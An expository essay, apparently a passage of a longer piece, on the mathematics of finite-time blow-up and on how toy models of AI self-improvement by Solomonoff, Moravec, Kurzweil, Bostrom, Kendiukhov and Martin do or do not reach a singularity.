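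A numerical solution can miss the singularity. In *Numerical integration of blow-up problems on the basis of non-local transformations*, Polyanin and Shingareva (2017) use dy/dt = be^y as a test problem and warn that standard methods with a fixed time step run past the singular point. With the simplest of these methods and half-year steps, the upload model gives a speed of 12 at two and a half years, four months after the true solution ends. At three years the speed is 210, so the first six steps show fast growth but no singularity. By the fourth year the speed is too large for the computer to represent.

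Hoel and Meo avoid the problem by taking shorter steps as the growth steepens and stopping at a high threshold instead of infinity. For the uploads, a threshold of 68 million times human speed would be enough to fix the date to within a second. Another common remedy that Polyanin and Shingareva describe is to swap the variables, and here the swap has a meaning of its own. It treats the calendar date as a function of the time worked:

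t = (1 − e^(−ky))/k.

This curve rises towards 26 months but never reaches it, and it has no singularity. The uploads would experience the process this way. After 39 years of work they would have one calendar second left, and after another 18 months they would have half a second.

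## Which feedback laws reach infinity in finite time?

The date of a blow-up can be worked out without solving the equation. Suppose a quantity y grows at a rate that depends only on its present size, so that dy/dt = f(y) for some rule f. To get the date, add up the time that each small gain takes. The bank that raises its interest rate with the balance pays $4,000 a year on $100,000, so at that level the next $100 takes about nine days. On $1 million it pays $400,000 a year, and the next $100 takes a little over two hours. In general a small gain dy takes a time dy/f(y), and the whole climb from y0 to infinity takes

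t* = ∫ dy/f(y), from y0 to infinity.

If dy/dt = f(y) and y starts at y0 at time 0, the time t* that y takes to reach infinity is the area under the graph of 1/f from y0 upwards. If this area is finite, y passes every finite level before t*. If it is infinite, y may still reach each level in turn, but there is no finite time by which it has passed them all. For y to reach infinity, f must also stay positive from y0 upwards, because growth stalls wherever f falls to zero.

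For the generous bank, the integral is 25 years. For dy/dt = e^y starting from y = 0, it is 1, the constant C in the solution. At a fixed 4 percent interest rate, the balance takes 17.3 years to double no matter how large it is, so the integral is infinite.

Toby Ord derives the test this way in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* and calls it the blow-up condition. Ichida (2026) states it as a standard theorem in *Criteria for memory-induced blow-up in distributed delay differential equations*. If f is positive and reasonably smooth from the starting point on, the solution lasts exactly the time given by the integral, and it blows up if and only if that time is finite.

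### Osgood's criterion

Mathematicians often call this test Osgood's criterion. León, Peralta and Villa-Morales (2014), in *An Osgood's criterion for a semilinear stochastic differential equation*, credit it to an 1898 paper by the American mathematician W. F. Osgood. The credit is a little loose, because in that paper, *Beweis der Existenz einer Lösung der Differentialgleichung dy/dx = f(x,y)*, Osgood asked instead when an equation with a given starting point has only one solution. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Osgood criterion* uses the name for a test of uniqueness.

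Finite-time blow-up and uniqueness of solutions depend on the same kind of integral. Suppose two solutions start from the same point, and the gap u between them grows no faster than ω(u). The time the gap takes to grow from zero to any positive width is then at least the integral of du/ω(u) from zero to that width. If that integral is infinite, the gap never opens and the two solutions are the same.

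Substituting u = 1/y moves infinity to zero and turns the question of finite-time blow-up into Osgood's question of whether two solutions that start at the same point can separate. Osgood's examples of rates too slow for solutions to separate include u log(1/u) and u log(1/u) log log(1/u). The substitution turns these into y log y and y log y log log y, two of the laws Ord uses to show that very fast growth need not blow up.

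### Powers, and what lies between them

Most models of AI research assume a power law, dA/dt = kA^p, where A is the level of technology and p is the feedback exponent. The integral is finite exactly when p is above 1, and the wait is then

t* = 1/(k(p − 1)A0^(p − 1)).

The economists Aghion, Jones and Jones give the same date in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, writing the exponent as 1 + φ.

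If a technology starts at A = 1 and initially improves by 4 percent a year, A reaches infinity after 12.5 years with p = 3, 25 years with p = 2, 250 years with p = 1.1, and 2,500 years with p = 1.01. With p = 1, it never does. The last two cases are hard to tell apart from early growth, since the first doubling takes 17.27 years with p = 1.01 and 17.33 years with p = 1, a difference of about three weeks.

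Within this family, any growth faster than exponential blows up, but only because the family consists of powers. Polyanin and Shingareva give two quick checks. Blow-up requires f(A)/A to rise without limit, and it is certain if f grows at least as fast as some power of A greater than the first. The law dA/dt = A log A meets the first condition but not the second, so these checks don't settle whether it blows up.

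The equation dA/dt = A log A is easy to solve in terms of B = log A. The chain rule gives dB/dt = (1/A) × A log A = B, so B grows exponentially. A is therefore an exponential of an exponential, A0^(e^t), which grows faster than any ordinary exponential but stays finite at all times.

The bank that adds four percentage points to its rate with every doubling follows a law of this type. After about 120 years, its customer's balance has doubled a thousand times and has more than 300 digits in dollars. After another 120 years, it has doubled a million times.

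Substituting B = log A also settles similar laws. If dA/dt = A(log A)², then dB/dt = B², which is hyperbolic, so B reaches infinity in finite time and so does A. If dA/dt = A log A log log A, then dB/dt = B log B, and A is a triple exponential. Ord extends this series by adding factors with more nested logarithms. None of the laws in the series blows up in finite time, but each would if its last factor were raised to any power above 1.

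The table leaves out constant factors and uses natural logarithms. Each wait starts at A = 10 and is given in its law's unit of time.

| dA/dt | A grows like | Faster than every exponential? | Wait for infinity from A = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/A | √t | No | Never |
| 1 | t | No | Never |
| log A | t log t | No | Never |
| √A | t² | No | Never |
| A | e^t | No | Never |
| A log A | e^(e^t) | Yes | Never |
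| A log A log log A | e^(e^(e^t)) | Yes | Never |
| A(log A)² | e^(1/(C − t)) | Yes | 0.43 |
| A^1.01 | 1/(C − t)^100 | Yes | 97.7 |
| A² | 1/(C − t) | Yes | 0.1 |
| A³ | 1/√(C − t) | Yes | 0.005 |
| e^A | −log(C − t) | Yes | 0.000045 |

Whether a law blows up in finite time depends on how it behaves as A goes to infinity, which can be a poor guide to growth before then. From A = 10 up to about 10^281, A log A is larger than A^1.01, so dA/dt = A log A gives faster growth throughout that range, even though it never blows up. It covers the range in 5.6 units of time, while dA/dt = A^1.01 takes 97.6 and then goes from 10^281 to infinity in less than 0.2. For actual machines, the lack of a singularity is therefore not a good reason to prefer the first law.

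No power of A lies in the narrow zone between exponential growth and blow-up, so a law with a randomly drawn exponent has no chance of falling there. A log A does lie there, and Ord thinks it is plausible if its two factors have different origins. For example, A might be the number of AI researchers, each of whom contributes in proportion to the logarithm of the total because colleagues' work helps a little. But a little duplicated effort, or a small rise in the difficulty of new ideas, would push the law out of the zone. Ray Kurzweil had earlier justified A log A by the same split into two factors, and preferred it to powers above 1 because they would produce infinite knowledge in a finite world.

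Aghion and colleagues call a growth explosion "Type I" if growth rates rise without bound but are finite at every moment, and "Type II" if output becomes infinite by some date. They read Kurzweil as predicting Type I and Vinge as predicting Type II.

Their example of Type I is an economy in which machines produce all goods while technology improves at a steady rate. The growth rate of output then rises exponentially. If technology improves by 2 percent a year and output initially grows by 6 percent a year, output growth reaches about 32 percent after a century and 220 percent after two. Growth accelerates because technology is assumed to improve steadily over time, with no feedback from output to research.

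For Type II, Aghion and colleagues automate research as well, so ideas and capital each speed up the other's growth. The integral does not apply directly to two quantities that grow together, so they use a comparison instead. In a simplified version of the model, ideas always grow faster than they would under a single power law with exponent 1 + φ/2. If φ is positive, growth under that law blows up in finite time, so ideas must blow up too.

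### What feedback does to a trend

Recursification turns a trend F(t) into the law dy/dt = F(y), so the table also shows how different trends change under it. A linear trend becomes exponential. A trend that grows as t² blows up, so the uploads would still reach infinity even if Moore's law were far slower than exponential. A trend that grows as log t becomes roughly t log t, which is slower than exponential and does not blow up.

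Yudkowsky's remark that sublinear returns make the recursified process slower than the original is wrong for uploads that start at human speed. Human engineers do one year of work per year and uploads do R(y) years, where R is the research curve, so the uploads are faster when R(y) is above 1 and slower when it is below 1, whether or not returns are sublinear.

Suppose both groups start with 0.1 units of work already done. If R(y) = √y, the uploads begin at about a third of human speed, and their total work overtakes the humans' after 2.7 units of time. If R(y) = y², they begin at a hundredth of human speed. Their total is y = 1/(10 − t), which stays below the humans' until t = 9.9 and becomes infinite at t = 10. So in this example the uploads stay behind for longer with increasing returns than with diminishing returns. Yudkowsky's remark holds permanently if the research curve levels off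 below 1, say at 0.8, because the uploads then never reach human speed.

Osgood's original question, whether the solution is unique, returns when y starts at exactly zero. If R(y) = y or y², the only solution is y = 0 for all time, because uploads on chips of speed zero do no work and so never improve the chips. If R(y) = √y, that solution exists, but so do y = t²/4 and solutions that stay at zero for any length of time before growing, so the rule alone does not determine when the research begins. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics uses powers below 1 as its standard example of an equation with infinitely many solutions from one starting point.

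### Why a finite record cannot settle the matter

As long as f stays positive, any finite stretch of the climb takes a finite time. It therefore adds only a finite amount to the integral and doesn't affect whether the total is finite. This is what Ord means by calling blow-up a global property of f. Weak growth over one range can be made up by strong growth over another. Even if f curves upwards everywhere, blow-up may not occur, as with f(A) = A log A.

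A customer with a fixed 4 percent rate has $102.4 million after 173 years. If the bank then starts to raise the rate in proportion to the balance, the account blows up 25 years later, and the customer could not have predicted this from the first 173 years of statements. Conversely, the generous bank could freeze its rate at 4,096 percent a year when the balance reached $102.4 million. The account would then grow exponentially, which is extremely fast at that rate, but it would not blow up in finite time.

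Researchers can measure the local strength of the feedback by its elasticity, the percentage rise in the rate of progress for a 1 percent rise in A. A power law has elasticity p at every level of A, so one accurate measurement shows whether A reaches infinity in finite time. If the feedback might not follow a power law, one measurement is not enough. The elasticity of A log A is 1 + 1/log A, which is 1.07 when A is a million and 1.04 when A is a trillion. For A(log A)², the elasticity is 1.14 and 1.07 at the same levels. Both elasticities are always above 1 and fall towards it as A grows, but only A(log A)² produces finite-time blow-up.

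Suppose an analyst takes such a measurement of a process that really follows dA/dt = A log A, and assumes a power law. At A = 1,000,000, the formula for t* gives a blow-up exactly one unit of time later. At that time, A is about 10^16, and a new measurement again puts the blow-up one unit away, as does every later one. The analyst is right that growth is accelerating, but A never reaches infinity in finite time.

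Ord advises counting an elasticity above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as limited evidence against, and watching how the elasticity changes. That seems reasonable, but the change won't always help either, as the two laws with falling elasticities show. Measurements of AI progress are also rough, and when a law is near the border between finite-time blow-up and slower growth, the outcome depends on small differences.

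Small disturbances to f usually don't change whether y blows up in finite time. If the uploads' chips stagnated for ten subjective years when they were running at 64 times human speed, the calendar delay would be less than two months. Large random shocks, however, can prevent blow-up. León and colleagues consider dy/dt = y²/2 with y = 1 at the start, which blows up at t = 2 without shocks. They show that blow-up is no longer certain after adding random shocks in proportion to y, with a standard deviation of about 100 percent per unit of time. A run of negative shocks early on can reduce y so much that the feedback is too weak for it to recover. The probability that y never blows up is 1/e, or about 37 percent.

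### Elo points and other scales

So far A has been a number with a definite meaning, such as a bank balance or the speed of a chip. AI capability has no agreed scale. Ord points out that this would be true even if everyone agreed on how to rank all AI systems from worst to best, because a ranking does not determine what number to assign to each system.

Chess has a well-established scale, the Elo rating, which uses the difference between two players' ratings to predict each player's expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half. *CHSM8* (2026), a paper on a chess-playing neural network, gives a formula in which a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one, and a lead of 800 to a hundred to one. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) explains that Elo is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, the player's strength in the Bradley–Terry model. That model sets the odds between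 two players equal to the ratio of their strengths.

Whether chess programs have improved linearly or exponentially therefore depends on the choice of scale. *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012) tracks them from about 1,500 points in the mid-1960s to an estimated 3,200 in 2011 and finds the slope "strikingly linear". It suggests that exponential growth in computing power was offset by exponential growth in the number of possible move sequences. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022), with data from 1957 to 2019, puts the average gain at 37.6 points a year. A gain of that size multiplies a program's odds against a fixed opponent by 1.24, so measured by those odds, the programs improved exponentially, by 24 percent a year.

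If a program gains points at that rate after drawing level with a player rated 2,800, its record on three scales is as follows:

| Years after drawing level | Elo rating | Odds against the player | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,800 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 3,176 | 8.7 to 1 | 89.7% |
| 20 | 3,552 | 76 to 1 | 98.7% |
| 30 | 3,928 | 661 to 1 | 99.8% |

The rating rises in a straight line, the odds grow exponentially, and the expected score flattens out. None of these is the true curve.

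Software efficiency is another possible scale. To measure the returns to research on the chess program Stockfish, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, converted its rating gains into efficiency gains. They equated about 100 Elo points with a doubling of efficiency, so a gain of 37.6 points a year is an improvement of 30 percent a year. A steady Elo gain has a feedback exponent of 0 if we measure in Elo points and 1 if we measure in efficiency or odds, so a figure for the returns to research means little unless we know the scale.

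Even the ranking can be unreliable. One version of the *CHSM8* network has a rating of 1,890 based on its games against Stockfish, below two rival programs at 2,001 and 2,021. But it beat both of them in head-to-head matches, with 57.5 and 56.1 percent of the points.

Taking logarithms does not change whether a model blows up, since A and log A always blow up together. Ord calls two measures "similar" if neither can grow without bound unless the other does too, so if one has a singularity, the other does as well. But one can grow superexponentially while the other does not. Under dA/dt = A log A, for example, A grows faster than any exponential, while log A grows exponentially. Modellers who don't believe in infinity therefore still have a good reason to care about blow-up, since, unlike superexponential growth, it does not depend on whether they measure A or log A.

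### Singularities that disappear

Some measures are not similar, because one of them has a top and the other does not. An expected score in chess can never exceed 100 percent, however strong the player. A cleaner example is Ord's AI system that becomes perfectly reliable. Suppose it gets 90 percent of its tasks right, and its error rate falls by one percentage point a year. After ten years it makes no mistakes. Now measure the same system by A, the average number of tasks per mistake. This begins at 10, reaches 20 after five years and 100 after nine, and is infinite after ten. It follows the equation

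dA/dt = 0.01A², with the solution A = 1/(0.1 − 0.01t),

which is the generous bank's law with different constants. A forecaster who fitted a hyperbola to A would get the date exactly right, and on that date the system would make its last mistake.

Physicists call this a coordinate singularity, meaning that it results from the choice of coordinates and disappears under a different choice. Ord's example is the edge of a black hole, where Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description breaks down mathematically. Physicists took decades to establish that the coordinates cause this breakdown. No change of coordinates removes the singularity at the black hole's center.

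Several measures of AI progress, such as the length of the tasks a system can complete, could go to infinity in this harmless way. Ord also doubts that unlimited computing efficiency would make a system good at everything. Current training works best where a program can check the answers, and progress elsewhere might level off no matter how much computing power was available. There is also less reason to expect runaway feedback from a measure like the time between mistakes, because working longer without a mistake does not in itself make the next round of research faster.

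The uploads' singularity also disappears if we measure the time they need for a task instead of their speed. Their speed relative to humans is s = 1/(1 − kt), so a year's work takes them 1/s = 1 − kt calendar years, which falls linearly from one to zero over the 26 months. But this change of scale helps the uploads' model less than it helps the model of the system that stops making mistakes, because a program can get every task of some kind right, whereas no computer can do a year's thinking in no time. The straight line must therefore bend before it reaches zero, and the uploads' model fails at the same point on either scale.

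## Which other toy models of self-improvement end in a singularity?

Several other writers have built models as simple as Yudkowsky's, in which a technology makes its own makers faster, more numerous or more intelligent, depending on the model. The blow-up condition shows which of these models reach infinity in finite time, but each answer relies on one or two assumptions that are easy to miss.

### Buying researchers

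Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, asked what would follow once a machine could do a human computer scientist's work. The model has three quantities. The size of the computer science community is c, which counts people and machines together and starts at 1, the human community alone. Computing power per dollar is x, which also starts at 1. R is the rate of spending on AI, and R = 1 means that a year's money would buy machines equal to the whole human community at the starting price. The equations are

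dc/dt = Rx and d(ln x)/dt = Ac.

According to the first, the community grows as fast as money can buy machines. According to the second, the percentage rate at which hardware improves is proportional to the size of the community working on it. With humans alone, computing power per dollar had been doubling every four years, so A is (ln 2)/4, or about 0.17. Dividing one equation by the other gives x in terms of c, and putting the result back into the first gives

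dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2.

Because of the c², the community becomes infinite in finite time for any positive R. Solomonoff calculates that this takes 4.62 years for R = 1, 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 years for R = 0.01. (Exact integration gives about a tenth of a year less in each case.) Cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long, because the human scientists keep making computers cheaper regardless of spending on AI.

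Ord simplifies the model to a series of doublings that take two years, then one year, then six months, and are all over within four years. In the original, the doubling time starts at four years and falls to two when the machines match the human community. A faster chip speeds up Yudkowsky's uploads, but in this model it only increases the computing power of the next purchase, not of the machines already in use. When c is large, it grows as the square root of x, so dx/dt is proportional to x^1.5. This feedback is weaker than that of the uploads, whose chip speed s grows at a rate proportional to s², but it is still strong enough to produce a singularity.

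Solomonoff also estimated when this would happen. A computer as powerful as a brain might cost $10 million in 1985, so 10,000 of them, enough to match the community, would cost $100 billion. Forty years of falling prices would reduce that to $100 million by 2025. Spending $10 million a year from then on gives R = 0.1, which puts the infinity about 11 years later, around 2036. Solomonoff thought infinity "a bit high" and expected the community to grow at least a hundredfold before the equations failed. Under the equations, it reaches that size only about six weeks before the infinity. He was least confident in the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper, because this had so far required a series of radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits.

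In an afterthought to the essay, he suggested that he had underestimated the benefit of large machines. Two experts "in the same head" would achieve more than two in the same room, because the parts of one machine can share everything they know, while scientists have to talk to each other. If so, research would increase more than proportionally with computing power, and the blow-up would come sooner.

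### How much must knowledge speed up computers?

Moravec's 1999 equation is the same as dy/dt = e^y. He assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies the speed of computers. He was thinking of independent inventions, such as a better sorting algorithm that halves the work, a simpler processor design that doubles the computation from the same number of circuits, and a new type of circuit that fits twice as many into the same space. These gains multiply, so speed V grows exponentially with the amount of knowledge W.

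He called this assumption "surely too optimistic" because much new knowledge makes old knowledge obsolete, and a larger store of knowledge takes more computing to search. He then tried weaker links between knowledge and speed. The model still reached a singularity when V was e^√W, and when a fourth root replaced the square root. Of these links, only V = W avoided a singularity, giving exponential growth instead.

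The result that surprised him lay between these cases. Suppose the power of each computer grows in proportion to knowledge, and so does the number of computers. Total computing power is then W². If humans also contribute at a constant rate of 1, the equation is

dW/dt = W² + 1, with the solution W = tan t,

which is infinite at t = π/2. Neither growth in power nor growth in numbers would be enough alone, since each gives only an exponential, but the two together blow up.

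The argument works with any power above 1, not only a square. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, replaced the earlier note with a simpler family of laws, dx/dt = x^((n+1)/n). Starting from x = 1, the solution is (n/(n − t))^n. As n grows, this approaches e^t and the singularity, at t = n, recedes to infinity. He also considered the laws with nested logarithms that Ord studied more than twenty years later, and wondered what an infinite product of such factors would do.

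In a mailing-list discussion of late 1999, *Re: Hans Moravec*, Hal Finney, a programmer who had worked out similar mathematics, doubted the other half of the loop, the assumption that knowledge would keep growing in proportion to total computing power. He expected diminishing returns, with some effort wasted on coordinating ever more computers and people. One way to include this is to let knowledge grow as V^a, with a below 1. If V = W², the singularity disappears once a falls to one half. If V = e^W, it remains for every positive a, because any positive power of an exponential is still an exponential. The objection therefore weakens the modest version of the model, V = W², but hardly affects the extravagant one, V = e^W, whose weakness is the assumption that speed grows exponentially with knowledge. Someone who replied on the list considered it a more serious problem that such exercises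 try to reinvent fifty years of economic research on growth.

Ray Kurzweil's equations begin with the same two quantities and never reach infinity. Sandberg, whose survey sets them out, explains that in the basic version the speed of technology is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge grows in proportion to that speed. This gives an ordinary exponential. Kurzweil then adds a third factor N, the resources that society devotes to computing, and assumes that N itself grows exponentially:

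dW/dt = kNW, with N = e^(gt).

The percentage growth rate of knowledge is now kN, which rises exponentially, so knowledge grows as an exponential of an exponential. It stays finite at every date because N depends only on time, an assumption for which Sandberg sees no clear reason. A world with more knowledge would presumably be richer and could spend more on computers, and any such feedback from knowledge, W, to N would bring the singularity back.

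Whether resources depend on knowledge makes a large difference even over a few decades. Suppose knowledge grows by 5 percent a year at first. If resources double every ten years regardless of knowledge, then after twenty years knowledge is about nine times its starting level and is growing by 20 percent a year. If resources instead grow in proportion to knowledge, knowledge becomes infinite after twenty years.

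Kurzweil's later law, dA/dt = A log A, does include feedback from knowledge to its own growth. His example was the internet, where doubling the number of users slightly increases the value to each user. Sandberg reports that Kurzweil thought the historical data might justify a double exponential, and only tentatively ruled out anything faster.

### Optimization power and recalcitrance

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gives a more general equation. The rate at which a system's intelligence I improves is the effort that goes into improving it, which Bostrom calls optimization power, divided by the difficulty of improving it, which he calls recalcitrance:

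dI/dt = O/R.

This is true by definition and gives no predictions until somebody specifies O and R. Bostrom's key step concerns the effort, O. At first nearly all of it comes from the project's staff and the rest of the world. If the system keeps improving, it reaches a "crossover", after which most of the effort is its own. O is then roughly equal to I, provided that intelligence and effort are measured in the same units.

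Ben Hoffman, in *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, works through the cases. Bostrom considers constant and falling recalcitrance, and Hoffman adds a case in which it rises:

| Recalcitrance | Growth under constant outside effort | Growth when the system supplies the effort |
|---|---|---|
| Rises in proportion to I | Slows down, as √t | Linear |
| Constant | Linear | Exponential |
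| Falls as 1/I | Exponential | Hyperbolic, with blow-up |

The growth law in the right-hand column is the one in the middle column multiplied by I. If recalcitrance follows a power law, the self-improving system therefore blows up if and only if a fixed team of outsiders would have made accelerating progress on it. If the team's progress would have been steady, self-improvement produces only exponential growth.

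It is hard to tell whether real technologies behave like the last row, because the effort behind them has seldom been constant. Bostrom's example is Moore's law, but according to Hoffman, a footnote in the book acknowledges that chipmakers have put in increasing resources, which weakens the example. If effort has grown at a fraction q of the growth rate of chip speed, the record implies that recalcitrance falls as 1/I^(1−q), and the feedback exponent after the crossover is 2 − q instead of 2. For example, if effort doubled every three years while chip speed doubled every eighteen months, the exponent would be 1.5 and the model would still blow up. If effort grew as fast as chip speed, the exponent would be 1 and there would be no blow-up.

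Hoffman cites research on many industries in which production doubled faster than costs halved. If cumulative production were the right measure of effort, the exponent would be below 1. But production is at best a rough proxy for work on improving the product, so the research doesn't settle whether the exponent is below 1.

Hoffman also lets the AI buy some of its improvements. Its intelligence depends on its software raised to a power α and its hardware raised to a power β. It writes the software itself and pays for the hardware by working in the wider economy. The growth law has the exponent α + β. With both powers at 0.6, improving only software or only hardware would soon bring diminishing returns, but improving both leads to a blow-up. The AI does best to spend α/(α + β) of its effort on software, which is half in this example, and the rest on earning money. Such a runaway AI would keep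 trading for as long as it could buy hardware, unlike the program in the usual picture, which rewrites itself in isolation.

Bostrom concludes that the step from human-level AI to superintelligence will probably take minutes to years, not decades. *Superintelligence 6*, a page from an online reading group on the book, argues that the equation does not support this, because the weak point is the assumption that AI would reach the crossover at all. For example, if Google's staff spend about 0.5 percent of their working hours searching, making its search engine 10 percent faster would save 0.05 percent of the company's working time, and its next improvement would come 1.0005 times as fast. To get near the crossover, Google would have to get most of what it needs to work from its own products.

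Bostrom also argues that recalcitrance may be low around the human level, because a machine that had just learned to read could absorb the whole internet, and a successful project could buy more hardware. A comment on the same page objects that a project would probably have done both before reaching human level. Large language models support the objection about reading, since their developers trained them on much of the internet long before anyone called them generally intelligent.

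### When AI takes over from its engineers

Bostrom's crossover and Yudkowsky's uploading both replace one growth law with another, and the next models differ mainly in how they make that change. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, uses the simplest method, an abrupt switch. He assumes that the level of AI, A, grows at a percentage rate proportional to the intelligence of its engineer. While the engineer is a human of constant intelligence I, dA/dt = kIA, so A grows exponentially. When A reaches I, the AI becomes the engineer, and the law becomes dA/dt = kA².

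To estimate a date, Kendiukhov measures A by processor performance, which doubles every 18 months, and sets the human level at 100 times that of the best machines of 2019. AI then takes ten years to match its engineers and another 2.16 years to reach infinity. Those 2.16 years are the same 26 months that Yudkowsky's uploads take, and they don't depend on I. The total is about twelve years, which gives a date around 2030. Kendiukhov regards this as a lower bound, partly because a computer as powerful as a brain may not be as intelligent.

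The figure of 100 comes from a median estimate of the brain's computing power, and the estimates that Kendiukhov cites run from 3 × 10^13 to 10^25 operations a second. Each factor of ten moves the date by five years, so the full range puts the singularity anywhere between about 2004 and 2061. No singularity occurred around 2004, so either the lowest estimates are wrong or processor speed is a poor measure of an engineer's ability.

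The past trend can't test the second stage either, because any law for the AI's own engineering fits the earlier data with a suitable k. Random shocks would make the change even harder to detect. In simulations with shocks proportional to A², a process that would blow up after 25 periods without shocks took about 26, 85 or 180 periods in different runs, and in some runs it had not blown up within 200. Strong shocks also made hyperbolic growth look exponential.

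An abrupt switch leaves out everything that AI contributes before it matches its engineers. The version that Moravec considered most realistic adds the two contributions together, so that dW/dt = 1 + V. With V = e^W, this makes

dV/dt = V + V².

Bostrom's equation gives the same law, up to constants, if recalcitrance falls as 1/I and the system's own effort adds to a constant outside effort by humans. The human effort dominates early on and produces Moore's law, and the system's effort dominates later and produces the blow-up. That happens exactly one Moore's law doubling time after the two efforts become equal. If the doubling time is 18 months, the humans' continued work shortens this last stage from 26 months to 18. Starting from Kendiukhov's one percent of human level, the whole process takes just under ten years instead of twelve.

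Sammy Martin wanted a model that could represent both a sudden takeoff and the continuous one that Paul Christiano expects. Martin (2020), in *Modelling Continuous Progress*, starts from Bostrom's equation and multiplies the self-improvement term by a fraction f, the share of the system's intelligence that it can usefully apply to improving itself:

dI/dt = cI + s × f(I) × I².

Here c is the constant effort from outside, and s is the overall strength of self-improvement. The fraction f rises along an S-shaped curve from near 0 to 1, passing one half at the level Martin identifies with artificial general intelligence (AGI). A parameter d sets how steep the curve is. If d is infinite, f jumps from 0 to 1 at the AGI level, as in Bostrom's scenario. With a smaller d, AI begins to help earlier and the change is smoother.

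Martin then rescaled the results so that the ordinary growth of I matched a world economy that doubles every 23 years, which he called an "irresponsible assumption". With a gradual onset and strong self-improvement, the next doublings took nine years, four years and about one year. That is close to Christiano's prediction that output will double over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles in a single year. With an abrupt onset, Martin reports two doublings of 23 years and then one of about a year. (Given the stated AGI level of three times the starting point, the jump should come partway through the second doubling and shorten it to about 14 years.)

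The gradual onset changes the path of I, but the solution still blows up for every positive d because f approaches 1 and the I² term eventually dominates. Only a different assumption about f at high levels of I would prevent this. If f fell as 1/I, for example, growth would settle into a steeper exponential.

Martin also finds that gradual takeoffs arrive sooner than sudden ones, in agreement with Christiano. Much of this result comes from the choice of curve. Flattening an S-curve around a fixed midpoint makes AI less useful above the AGI level and more useful below it, where progress is slow and help saves the most time. In the example with strong self-improvement, setting d = 1 means that AI supplies 37 percent of the improvement effort at the start. If the curve had stayed at zero until the AGI level and only then begun to rise, the gradual takeoff would have arrived later than the sudden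 one. Christiano's argument gives a reason to expect useful AI help before AGI, but the model assumes this help and so provides no evidence for it.

### Speed, numbers and quality

The models look more alike once the constants are gone:

| Model | What grows | Growth law | Blow-up? | Assumption that decides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky; Moravec, first version | Speed of the researchers or computers | s² | Yes | Each unit of work or knowledge multiplies speed |
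| Moravec, weaker version | Knowledge | W² + 1 | Yes | Computers gain in both power and number |
| Solomonoff | Number of researchers | c², plus a constant | Yes | More researchers make hardware improve faster |
| Kurzweil, with growing resources | Knowledge | e^(gt) × W | No | Resources follow the calendar |
| Bostrom, constant recalcitrance | Intelligence | I | No | Each gain costs the same effort |
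| Bostrom, falling recalcitrance | Intelligence | I² | Yes | Gains get easier as I rises |
| Kendiukhov | Level of AI | A² after the takeover | Yes | The AI's level sets its growth rate |
| Martin | Intelligence | cI + s × f(I) × I² | Yes | The usable share f approaches 1 |

Squared terms are common in the table because the modellers usually start with an exponential trend under human effort and multiply its growth rate by a quantity that the trend increases. Sandberg finds it unsurprising that so many models lead to rapid or infinite growth, since almost any increasing returns will produce it. He thinks the important question is whether a model with a strong connection to reality can do so. He cites Hamacher's criticism that the models of Moravec and Kurzweil are too coarse to include competition, coordination problems or resource allocation.

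Doubling the researchers' speed has the same effect in the equations as doubling their number, because both double the hours of work done. In practice, a researcher who thinks a thousand times as fast can finish a long chain of reasoning a thousand times sooner, while a thousand ordinary researchers may have to wait for one another's results. Finney's worry about coordination therefore applies more strongly to Solomonoff's growing community than to Yudkowsky's uploads.

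The variables in the last four rows behave like amounts of work, although the models seem to describe better thinking. If Bostrom's O equals I, a system with twice the intelligence does twice as much improving per day, as would two copies of the original. Kendiukhov measures the level of AI by processor performance, and Martin uses computing speed as a stand-in for intelligence. None of the equations represents an idea that the earlier machines would never have had, no matter how many there were or how long they worked. Sandberg's classification fits this reading, because he has a separate category for intelligence explosions but puts the models of Solomonoff, Moravec and Kurzweil under accelerating change and self-improving technology.

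Modellers have a practical reason for this choice, since speed and hours of work have units and quality of thought does not. Ord notes that the same choice appears in recent models of AI research, which track computing efficiency. He says they describe an "efficiency explosion", or more precisely a labour explosion. He regards such a model as something of a lower bound, because an AI that could make its successors more efficient could also try to make them smarter, and would presumably do whichever helped more. That is reasonable if efficiency gains continue at the assumed rate. If they run out early, the bound fails, and any further acceleration would have to come from better thinking, which the models leave out.

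## What happens when each round takes time and progress has a ceiling?

A computer program that solves dy/dt = e^y in fixed time steps continues past the time of the blow-up. Numerical analysts count this as an error, because the steps are only meant to approximate the smooth curve. But an AI company trains a model, uses it in research for some months and then trains the next one, so capability actually rises in steps and the smooth curve is the approximation. Toby Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that infinity in finite time becomes much harder to reach once a mathematical model includes these steps.

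Treating separate rounds as continuous growth often does no harm. If a microphone stands 30 metres from its loudspeaker, each round of feedback takes about a tenth of a second, because the sound has to travel that distance. The volume rises in steps, but they are so short that listeners often don't notice them. Rounds of AI research can last months or years, so the approximation may be less accurate there.

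### Rounds of fixed length

Ord calls the time that one trip round the improvement loop takes the generation time, a term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. If A(n) is the level of capability after n rounds, the stepwise version of dA/dt = f(A) is

A(n+1) = A(n) + f(A(n)).

If every round takes the same time, no choice of f produces a blow-up, because only finitely many rounds fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount.

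Growth can still be extremely fast. If f(A) = A² and capability starts at 2, it rises to 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million, with the number of digits roughly doubling each round. If f(A) = e^A and capability starts at 0, it rises to 1, 3.7, 45 and 3 × 10^19, and after the fifth round it has about 14 billion billion digits. From the same start, the smooth equation dA/dt = e^A reaches infinity by the end of the first round.

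The argument does not require rounds of equal length. If every round takes at least a week, growth is no faster than it would be if every round took exactly a week, and in that case it never reaches infinity.

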